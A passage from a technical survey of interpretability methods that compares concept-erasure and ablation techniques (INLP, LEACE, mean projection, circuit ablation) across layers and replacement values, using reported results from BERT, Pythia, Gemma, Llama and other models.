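| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) removes one probe's direction after another. RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal prevents any linear probe from recovering the feature. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of each probe's decision boundary. The three nonlinear methods follow the gradient of a small neural network trained as a probe.

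For any one method, making the intervention stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, as the overlap example predicts. The trade-off was much weaker between methods. AlterRep beat all three nonlinear methods on both scores, and it was three times as complete as INLP while only 0.06 less selective. The ranking also depended on the layer. The nonlinear methods had the highest harmonic means of the two scores in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the highest in layers 10 to 12. The highest in any layer came from FGSM and PGD in layer 4.

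The reliability of these scores depends on the probes. Removals may score lower on completeness because there are no real examples without grammatical number. This does not affect flips, because a flipped vector for "boy" has a natural counterpart in the vector for "boys". The removal methods also look more complete and less selective with linear validation probes than with the nonlinear probes used for the table, although their order within each layer stays much the same.

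Canby and colleagues also found that more complete interventions generally changed BERT's choice of verb more. At most strengths, AlterRep, which flips a feature instead of removing it, reversed nearly all of BERT's correct answers, while the effects of the removal methods followed no clear trend. This fits the argument that more complete interventions have more consistent effects. The evidence is indirect, though, because flipping a feature should change the verb more than removing it does, and the experiment did not compare refitted interventions.

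*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70m. For Pythia on the Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.32, while FGSM had 0.44 and 1.00 respectively. The paper's own method does well on both, with 0.93 and 0.85. It moves the final activation to raise the score of the desired verb form and lower that of the original, without using a probe to find the direction.

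A method can also do badly on both scores. For agreement across a prepositional phrase in Llama, PGD scored only 0.37 for completeness and 0.36 for selectivity, while the new method scored 1.00 and 0.94. Some methods score 1.00 on both in other sets of sentences. Those results are less impressive than they look, because the neighbouring property there is the type of preposition near the verb, which probably varies little in sentences built around relative clauses.

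### Amnesic probing and its two controls

Removing a property can also show whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's final vector for each word, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94.12 per cent before any property was removed.

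They added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage comes from losing that many dimensions. The second restores the property by appending a short code for its true value to each vector and retraining the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the ablation must also have removed something else.

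Removing coarse parts of speech (12 categories, such as noun and verb) lowered accuracy to 61.92 per cent, while removing random directions left it at 89.65 per cent. Restoring the labels raised it to 97.26 per cent. Removing phrase boundaries had almost no effect, although a probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy. The result for dependencies, the grammatical relations between words, was less clear. Accuracy fell to 7.05 per cent, but random removal also lowered it to 12.31 per cent, and restoring the labels raised it to only 73.78 per cent. Elazar and colleagues think this is partly because INLP had removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

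### Removing the same property with fewer directions

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average vector for each category, subtracts the average of all the others, and projects out the resulting directions in a single step. LEACE also uses the labels to find a small subspace, but it guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Both methods remove at most one direction per category, which means at most 41 for dependencies, whereas INLP removed 779. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

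| Removal | Dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

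For dependencies and fine parts of speech, INLP does less damage than the random control, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE pass the control for all three properties and remove nearly as much information as INLP. A new probe for dependencies was 76.77 per cent accurate on the original vectors, 9.73 per cent after INLP and 14.33 per cent after either of the other methods. Always guessing the most common relation would score 11.44 per cent.

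The random controls, however, are too harsh for INLP and too mild for mean projection. In a space of 768 dimensions, removing 779 random directions almost certainly leaves nothing, so 4.67 per cent is probably what BERT scores by guessing the same word every time. INLP's directions overlap, so they remove fewer dimensions than their number suggests. In a second version of the experiment, where BERT couldn't see the word, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. The average cosines in that version imply that, for dependencies, mean projection removed about a third of each vector's squared length, while 41 random directions removed about 6 per cent.

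Restoring the labels is therefore the better test. It raised accuracy for dependencies to 87.06 per cent after INLP, 96.75 per cent after mean projection and 96.58 per cent after LEACE. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to intact vectors raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so these figures should be compared with about 97 to 98 per cent rather than the original 94.12 per cent. Mean projection and LEACE come within about a point or two of full recovery, but INLP falls short by around ten points, evidently because it removed much more than information about dependencies.

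The more selective methods may also be more stable. For fine parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues reported an accuracy of 12.31 per cent after INLP and 56.47 per cent after random removal, so INLP passed its control. In the repetition, accuracy was 14.60 per cent after INLP and 4.86 per cent after random removal, so INLP failed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors in INLP's training, which made it remove 765 directions instead of 585. Removing the extra 180 left the random control with almost no dimensions. Mean projection avoids this source of instability because the number of categories fixes the number of directions it removes. However, the published results come from single runs, so this advantage is plausible but has not been measured.

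### How a better eraser eases the tension

Mean projection and LEACE left the dependency probe with the same accuracy, but mean projection lowered word accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 7.3 for LEACE. Mean projection may have damaged more information unrelated to dependencies, or it may have removed nonlinear information about dependencies that LEACE left in place.

The overlap example shows how an eraser can do less damage. Projection ablation uses one vector both to measure the target and to subtract it. An oblique projection uses two: it measures along $u$, where the neighbour has no component, and subtracts along $t$:

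$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot u}{t \cdot u}\,t.$$

If $h = a\,t + b\,n$, then $h \cdot u = 0.8\,a$ and $t \cdot u = 0.8$, so the formula subtracts exactly the target's component, $a\,t$, and leaves the neighbour's, $b\,n$, unchanged. The 36 per cent loss in the original example therefore results from overlap combined with orthogonal projection. The formula is an oblique projection, and LEACE applies exactly the same one when the two properties vary independently and nothing else varies.

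In real text, properties are often correlated. If plural subjects appear more often in sentences about people, the difference between plural and singular averages includes a component for people, and LEACE removes that as well. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes an extension called SPLICE, which lets the researcher name something to protect. If $z$ is the property to remove, $y$ the one to keep, and $\Sigma$ their covariance with the activation $x$, the projection $P$ must satisfy

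$$P\,\Sigma_{x,z} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{x,y} = \Sigma_{x,y}.$$

This can't work if the two covariances point in the same direction. *MUtE* (2026) allows for such a conflict by defining an optimal eraser as one that removes the concept perfectly and keeps as much useful information as possible.

An oblique cut can also shift the damage to an unprotected property. In the example, a third property along $u$ with a strength of 1 would become a signal of −0.75 along $n$, so it would look like the opposite of the neighbour. If the cosine between $t$ and $n$ were 0.95, the false signal would be −3.04. An oblique cut disturbs other properties more as $t$ and $n$ get closer. An off-target test on the protected property alone could miss this if the third property is absent from the test prompts.

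### Circuits that are consistent or specific, but rarely both

Most of these experiments measure either stability or selectivity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured a form of each for circuits, which are sets of model parts that together account for a behaviour. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice science questions and completing a sentence with the right name.

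For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consists of the parts that made the cut in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's own set that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

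$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B,$$

so it is zero if ablating a task's own circuit does no more harm than ablating another task's. They did this for large components (attention heads and whole feed-forward networks) and for single neurons inside the feed-forward networks, using two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
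|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent but not very specific, and neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. SAE entries also show this trade-off. In Gemma-2-2B, their consistency averaged 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons, and the two were about equally specific.

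For components, the pattern arises partly because the units are large. Gemma-2-2B has only 234 components, so the top 10 per cent is 24. With EAP-IG, those 24 include between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 feed-forward networks. Any two tasks will therefore have similar circuits, and ablating almost every feed-forward network should ruin any task. The component result is an extreme case of widely used parts having repeatable but unselective effects when ablated.

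Neuron consistency is low, but it measures only whether the same neurons recur across examples, not whether the ablation's effect does. Li and Subramani tested the circuits on 200 new questions per task, and ablating the neuron circuits lowered accuracy by much more than ablating random sets of the same size. The difference averaged about half of the intact model's accuracy. So an ablation can have a repeatable effect on a task even when most of the important neurons change from one example to the next. The component circuits are less stable than they look. Circuits for the same task from the two estimation methods had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits for different tasks from EAP-IG alone had an overlap of 0.56.

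Addition is an exception to the trade-off, because some of the components that appear in every addition example are still fairly specific to addition. Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in all 1,000 addition examples and excluded those that appeared just as consistently in another task. Ablating the remaining components removed 95 per cent of the models' accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

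The name task shows why stable entries may not be selective. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the SAE entries shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top entries lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared entries represent the sentence template, and that the entries that select the name differ from example to example. A search for shared entries alone would therefore have missed the ones that select the name.

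### A law or a tendency

Within a single method, removing a property more completely almost always makes the ablation less selective. If the property overlaps with others, removing more of the space around it eventually damages them too. But this trade-off does not determine how much selectivity a complete ablation must lose, and it is an even weaker guide to whether the effect will repeat. INLP is less selective than mean projection and probably less stable too.

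Some effects are both repeatable and well confined, such as those of the SAE entry for patients' names in Llama-3.1-8B and the language directions in Qwen3.6-27B, even though these directions overlap with one another. So stability and selectivity tend to pull against each other, but not always. The tension is strongest for large components, for methods that remove many directions, and for candidates chosen by the size of their effect.

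The conflict between stability and selectivity is unavoidable only when two behaviours depend on exactly the same direction. In that case, no eraser can disrupt one behaviour without disrupting the other, and the direction is not dedicated to either.

Stability alone does little to distinguish a dedicated feature from a general-purpose one, because ablating either can produce a large effect in every sample. If an effect becomes more repeatable only after the researcher removes more directions, or ablates at all layers instead of one, the wider ablation needs its own off-target tests, because the selectivity score from the narrower ablation no longer applies.

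## How does the choice of layer change the result?

Removing a direction at one layer does not keep it out of later layers, because each layer adds something new to the residual stream. If $f(h^{\ell})$ stands for everything the next layer adds, then

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + f(h^{\ell}).$$

Projecting out $v$ after layer $\ell$ sets the component along $v$ to zero, but the next layer's update $f$ can add to that component again. The update can restore the same property if the property is also encoded in another direction, or if the layer's attention heads copy it from another token position.

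An invented model has 12 layers and receives the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". Attention heads in layers 4 and 8 each copy the grammatical number of "keys" to the position of "cabinet" by adding 1 along $v$. Layer 10 raises the score of "are" in proportion to the total along $v$, and nothing else uses $v$. The table shows the effect of projecting out $v$ at "cabinet" after a single layer.

| Projection after layer | Can a probe read number there beforehand? | Signal that reaches layer 10 |
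|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | no | 2 |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | yes | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | yes | 0 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | yes | 2 |

An early projection has no effect because the model hasn't written the number yet, and a late one has no effect because layer 10 has already read it. A projection after layers 4 to 7 has only half the full effect because layer 8 writes the number again. Ablation has its full effect at only two of the nine layers where a probe can read the number.

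### Directions that come back

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) tracks the return of one such direction, the average of the residual stream. After its removal at layer 6, the stream's cosine with it was 0.16 below normal at layers 10 and 14, 0.10 below at layer 18, and back to normal by layers 26 to 30. The average output of every layer points partly along this direction, so it builds up again even if no later layer changes its behaviour. This differs from self-repair, in which later components respond to the damage. This direction is also easy to restore because an average is much the same for every input, whereas a direction for grammatical number can return only if later layers can still determine the number.

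Ablation can also come too late to affect the answer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer through layer 32, the last, while the model did three-digit additions. Starting at layer 16 or earlier destroyed accuracy, but starting at layer 17 or later left it almost unchanged. Since information moves between positions only through attention, everything the model needs must reach the last token by the end of layer 16. Ablating a digit's direction at the digit's own position after that layer would therefore probably not change the answer, even if a probe could still read the digit there.

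### Carried forward or computed anew

An early ablation should weaken a later feature only if the model carries that feature forward. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, propose a test for this. They fit a linear map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream $k$ layers later, at the same token:

$$\hat{h}^{\ell+k} = T h^{\ell} + b.$$

They then take an SAE entry from the later layer, with decoder vector $d$, and compare the predicted component $d \cdot \hat{h}^{\ell+k}$ with the real one. If the map explains nearly all the variance ($R^2$ close to 1), they conclude that the model transported the feature linearly. A low $R^2$ suggests that later layers computed the feature nonlinearly, or that attention brought it from another token, which this map cannot detect.

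In Gemma 2 2B, many features at layer 10 had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier. Fewer features reached that level over longer distances, and fewer did at layer 20 than at layer 10. Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how many of the stream's 2,304 dimensions take part in linear transport to layer 10. Their estimates were 2,198 over one layer and 1,291 over ten. These figures come from one model and two target layers.

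A high $R^2$ is only limited evidence that a later layer inherits a feature from an earlier one, because a map can predict the feature's later value even when part of that value comes from elsewhere. In the invented model above, the signal at "cabinet" is 1 after layer 5 and 2 after layer 8. A map that doubles the signal predicts the later value perfectly, yet half of that value is newly copied from "keys" and would survive an ablation at layer 5. Szablewski and Masiak also replaced real activations with predicted ones, which barely harmed the model's predictions of text. This shows that the map is accurate, but not which route the information took. A more direct test is to project out $v$ at the early layer and measure the component along $v$ at the later one.

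### One layer, a window or every layer

Ablating at a single layer tests whether the model depends on the signal stored there and cannot replace it. Ablating over a window of layers also removes what the layers inside the window add, so it can detect a signal that the model builds up over several layers.

Ablating at every layer changes the update rule to

$$h^{\ell+1} = P\left(h^{\ell} + f(h^{\ell})\right), \qquad P = I - vv^{\top},$$

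which has the same effect as editing the model's weights so that no component can write along $v$. This tests whether the model needs the direction anywhere. If behaviour doesn't change, that is a more informative null than one from a single layer, because $v$ had no chance to come back. But a large effect doesn't show where the model needs it, and the ablation also blocks every unrelated use of $v$. Jalal-Kamali, for example, ablated a direction from layer 40 at all 80 layers, and the same vector may mean something else at layer 5 or layer 75.

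Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, give examples of how the result can change when an ablation covers more layers. For each of several models trained on both images and text, they computed the difference between the average text and image representations, then projected out this direction while the model answered text-only questions. In a model called Liquid, removing the direction at layer 27 lowered accuracy on navigation questions from 54.8 to 42.0 per cent but raised it on logic questions. Removing it completely at all of layers 21 to 27 severely reduced accuracy on both types of question.

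Ablating at more layers can also do less damage. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction at layer 8 alone lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, but removing it at each of layers 0 to 8 lowered accuracy by only 28.7. This can happen because the earlier ablations change the input to layer 8, which may then compute something different. The quality of the fitted directions probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each layer, using images of random pixels, and in the first few layers these were quite unlike the directions they got from real photographs. Removing the photograph directions at layers 0 to 8 lowered accuracy by 78.0 points.

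### Readable everywhere, causal at layer 5

Zhang and colleagues found an especially sharp contrast between readable and causal layers in Chameleon-7B, which has 32 layers. A probe could tell navigation questions from logic questions with perfect accuracy at every layer. That was easy, since one set contains words like "left" and the other words like "True", so it says nothing about where the model does anything. The ablation effect, however, depended heavily on the layer:

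| Layer ablated | Change in accuracy on navigation |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4, one at a time | a fall of at most 6.0 points |
| 5 | −27.6 |
| 6 | −20.8 |
| 7 | −21.2 |
| 20 | +0.8 |

Ablating layer 5 raised accuracy on logic questions by 5.6 points. Removing the direction after layer 4 has little effect, but removing it after layer 5 has a large one. Given the update rule, layer 5 itself probably writes most of the signal that matters. By layer 20, the model no longer depends on that signal.

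It is less clear what the signal does. The navigation questions ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that had only lost the ability to track position should therefore score close to 50 per cent. Chameleon scored 42.0 per cent before the ablation and 14.4 per cent after it, so the ablation must have made many answers unusable or pushed the model towards the wrong one. The result is better evidence of where ablation disrupts these answers than of where the model does spatial reasoning.

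In another model, Emu3, ablation harmed navigation in two separate windows, layers 0 to 7 and layers 24 to 31. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the windows hold redundant copies of the same information, because ablating either one affected the tasks in similar proportions. But if the copies were redundant, ablating one should have little effect, because the model could use the other. The results would fit better with two stages of one process. However, the effect in the later window disappeared when Zhang and colleagues refitted the direction with real photographs, so which layers appear to matter can depend on how researchers find the direction.

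A layer can also affect the model's answer when probes can read little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes and used activation patching, which copies an activation from one input into the model's run on another. In the middle layers, they copied the activation of one shape from an image with two shapes onto the same shape in an image where it was alone. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although probes could recover little about the count from such activations. In the last layers, probes recovered the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the activation no longer changed the answer. By then, the model had presumably moved the count to the separate token from which it produces its output.

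The result also depends on where within a layer the ablation is applied. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports weak effects from removing probe directions from the residual stream. Removing them from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention heads look, reduced attention to the latest unclosed bracket by 0.78 with 8 directions and by 0.89 with 32. However, the second ablation also removes more, because it deletes everything in the affected part of the query, including what other residual-stream directions contribute to it.

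### What a new probe recovers

In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang compares readable and causal layers across several models. Jiang used three tasks that require a model to track a changing state: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the result of repeatedly reordering three items, and the current nesting depth in a sequence of brackets. Jiang trained small four-layer models of five kinds on these tasks. Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on all three tasks and the larger Pythia-410M on brackets, with four random seeds each. At every layer of the fine-tuned models, Jiang trained a linear probe for the state, projected out the probe's direction, and compared the damage with that from projecting out random directions at the same layer.

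The table gives the results for brackets. The loss is the percentage of the model's above-chance accuracy that ablation removes. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most sensitive layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

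In all three models, ablation on the bracket task did the most damage several layers before the probe was most accurate. The largest losses were 41 to 141 times those from ablating random directions, so they are not noise. The layer where the loss peaked is less certain, because the standard deviation across seeds was about 20 points, and for Pythia-410M it was larger than the average loss. The other tasks did not show this gap. On parity and reorderings, probe accuracy and ablation loss in Pythia-160M both peaked at the last layer, with losses below 4 per cent, and in Mamba no layer's loss was clearly larger than the loss from random directions.

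Mamba's loss at layer 23 was tiny, although only a normalisation step and the output step follow that layer. The output step must therefore have been able to get the bracket depth from directions other than the probe's. Jiang tested for this leftover information by training a new probe on the ablated activations, and it was about as accurate as the old one. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after ablation in the first layer of the small bracket transformer, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in the last layer of the small parity Mamba. It stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 runs, and recovered even when Jiang removed every direction the probe used to tell the classes apart.

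This is why Jiang denies that ablating one direction tests whether a model *needs* a property. Suppose the model stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. Accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. Neither result shows how the model would perform without $y$, because the layer still contains it. The ablation does show whether the model relies on that direction, which is a narrower question but often the relevant one.

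To test whether the models depended on the directions that linear probes found, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove them until no linear probe beat chance or the number of directions reached a limit. For parity and reorderings in the small models, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing all the directions found this way reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 3.9 per cent for random subspaces of the same size. The exception was the small Mamba on parity, where performance fell by 46 per cent on average and did not fall with one seed, although a linear probe could no longer detect parity.

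The ablation results are strong evidence that most of the small models depend on the information the probes detect. In the fine-tuned models, the removal was usually incomplete, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. On brackets, removing 256 random directions from Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions was enough to reduce performance by 42 per cent. Jiang ran this test at only one layer per model, so it doesn't show at which layer the models depend on this information most.

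Each layer needs its own controls. When Jiang removed all of a probe's directions for parity from the fine-tuned Mamba, removing random subspaces of the same size did at least as much damage at 22 of 24 layers. Canby and colleagues found in BERT that the layer can also change which method works best. Researchers also need to check that the probe and the ablation use the same vector. For Pythia, standard software returns the last layer's activation after a final normalisation, whereas an ablation usually changes the activation before that step. A mismatch of this kind earlier made it look as if the fine-tuned Mamba had no sensitive layer.

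### Steering fails where patching works

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of syntax, shows that the conclusion can depend heavily on the intervention as well as the layer. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John does. Lu, Wang and Huang wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German and asked models who leaves. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25 per cent of the "promised" type correctly, although a probe could recover the answer from its activations with 90 per cent accuracy.

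Lu and colleagues first tried steering. At the probe's best layer, they added and subtracted the probe's direction at up to five times the activations' standard deviation, and none of the 32 answers they tracked changed. They then tried patching, replacing the whole activation at three token positions with that from another sentence. They measured how much more often patching corrected a wrong answer when the model had answered the other sentence correctly than when it had not. The table gives the results for "promised" sentences.

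| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Advantage of a correct source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 18 | 18 to 20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

In the base models, patching worked best at or near the layer where the probe worked best. In the two models trained to follow instructions, patching worked best ten layers later. Lu and colleagues conclude that this training delays the point at which the model can use the information to produce its output.

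The results show that the effect of patching depends on the layer, but the ten-layer delay is less certain. The search for the best patching layer started at the probe's best layer, so it could not have found an earlier one. For "promised" sentences alone, the probe was best at layer 19 of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which reduces the delay to seven layers. In the 14B model, patching at layer 27 helped with "promised" sentences but had the reverse effect on "told" sentences (−0.42), which is odd if the model's output draws the answer from that layer. Steering failed at layer 16, but this does not show that it would fail at layer 26, where patching worked.

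### The best of 32 layers

Choosing the layer with the largest effect also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a direction has no effect at any of 32 layers, and a researcher tests each layer at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

In a real model the tests are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. This usually makes the chance lower than 81 per cent, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

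Reporting only the layer with the largest effect also inflates the size of that effect. The largest of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.1 on average. If a model has 32 layers and each layer's measured effect has a standard error of 3 points, the best layer will show an effect of about 6 points on average, even when the true effect is zero at every layer.

Chameleon's drop of 27.6 points at layer 5 is too large to be an accident of this kind. But with 250 questions, a drop of that size has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, so layer 5's lead of six or seven points over layers 6 and 7 could be partly luck. When Zhang and colleagues ablated layer 5 again in a later experiment, the drop was only 13.2 points. The procedure also differed between the two runs, so selection is only one possible reason for the smaller drop.

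The simplest remedy is to fix the layer in advance, using earlier work or a rule that ignores the ablation results. Choosing the layer with the best probe accuracy may not identify a single layer. In Jiang's small bracket models, the probe scored 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on how the software broke ties. Jiang took the shallowest layer within 0.5 points of the maximum. Fixing the layer makes the test fair, but the test can miss the effect if the model is sensitive at a different layer.

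Another remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and measure the effect on the rest. Zhang and colleagues did this for the *strength* of their ablations, which they chose on 125 questions and tested on another 125. For Emu3's early window, the gap between the damage to navigation and the damage to logic was 20.0 points on the new questions, close to the original 20.8. The same split would work for layers if the researcher also fitted the direction without the test questions. It would give an unbiased estimate of the effect at the chosen layer, but it wouldn't prove that this layer is better than its neighbours.

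A third option keeps all the data and puts the controls through the same search. The researcher sweeps each of $B$ control directions across all the layers and records its largest effect, $M_b$. If $M$ is the candidate's largest effect, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \geq M\}}{B + 1}.$$

This maximum-statistic null accounts for the similarity between layers because the controls pass through the same layers. If the candidate has a separate fitted direction at each layer, shuffling the labels and refitting at every layer gives a good control. Dividing each effect by the spread of the control effects at that layer also helps, because otherwise most of the maxima will come from the noisiest layers.

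The maximum-statistic null needs fewer controls than correcting each layer separately. With 500 random directions as controls, the number Jiang used in the main tests on the small models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. Multiplying it by 32 to correct for the number of layers gives 0.064, so no layer could be significant at the 5 per cent level. With the maximum-statistic null, the p-value can still be as low as 0.002.

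### What "localised" can mean after a sweep

If a sweep of single-layer ablations passes one of these tests, "localised" can mean that the behaviour is more sensitive to the direction in one range of layers than elsewhere. In this range, the model stores a signal that later layers use but don't write again. The model may first compute the property in an earlier layer. In the invented model, ablation has its largest effect at layers 8 and 9, but half of the signal is already present from layer 4.

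To claim that the model uses the direction *only* in that range, the researcher has to ablate the other layers too. If the claim is right, ablating the whole range should have about the same effect on the target behaviour as ablating every layer, and ablating every layer outside the range should have almost none. For Chameleon, the second test would mean removing the direction at layers 0 to 4 and 8 to 31 together and checking whether accuracy on navigation stays near 42 per cent.

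## How does the replacement value change the result?

Projection ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, but later layers read zero as a value like any other, and researchers could put a different value there. In general, they replace the component $h \cdot v$ with some number $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Choosing $c = 0$ gives the projection formula. Researchers also have to choose a replacement value when they ablate a neuron or a whole attention head, and most of the evidence about this choice comes from those cases.

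### Five replacement values

| Method | Replacement value $c$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the activation has no component along $v$? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[h(X') \cdot v]$ | What happens if the component stops varying with the prompt? |
| Resample | $h(x') \cdot v$ | What happens if the component comes from a random other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x)) \cdot v$ | What happens if the component reflects the opposite value of one property? |
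| Optimal | $\arg\min_c \mathbb{E}[L(M_c(X), M(X))]$ | How well can the model do with no information about the prompt along $v$? |

Mean ablation averages over a reference set of prompts $X'$, and resampling draws one prompt $x'$ at random. For counterfactual ablation, the researcher writes a matched prompt $\pi(x)$, such as "The key to the cabinet" when $x$ is "The keys to the cabinet". In the last row, $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M_c(X)$ is its output with the component fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are.

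*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two methods should agree when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which ablated the top 1 per cent of units for each kind of grammatical error in seven models, supports this. In the five models whose average activations were almost zero, the damage from zero ablation and the damage from mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

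Zero ablation and mean ablation can also produce similarly large effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the same five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with means.

Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation, partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. That is a weak reason to prefer zero ablation, because the clearer differences it shows between groups could come from differences in the heads' average outputs, which carry no information about the prompt.

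### Two causes of damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. It can delete information about the prompt, or it can insert information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the activation, which they call spoofing.

Suppose a model gives the right verb a probability of 99 per cent when the component for grammatical number is correct, 1 per cent when it has the opposite value, and 50 per cent when it carries no information. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when the information is deleted and 4.6 nats when the opposite number is inserted. If half of the reference prompts are plural, resampling inserts the right number half of the time, so the average loss is 2.3 nats. The resampled value carries no more information about the prompt, on average, than a constant would, but the average loss is more than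 three times as large.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, similarly distinguish lost information from the noise caused by abnormal activations. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, and added a method that sets each neuron to its most common value. With half of the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60 per cent to 51 with the most common values, 50 with means and 48 with zeros. Values from random characters, random tokens or generated text lowered it to between 18 and 27 per cent. In RoBERTa, however, random tokens did the least damage when 90 per cent of the neurons were ablated.

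For some of the neurons, the distribution of activations had two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a distribution may fall between the peaks, so mean ablation can also set the neuron to a value it rarely takes.

Resampled values have a related problem, because replacing one coordinate with its value from another prompt can create a combination that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre.

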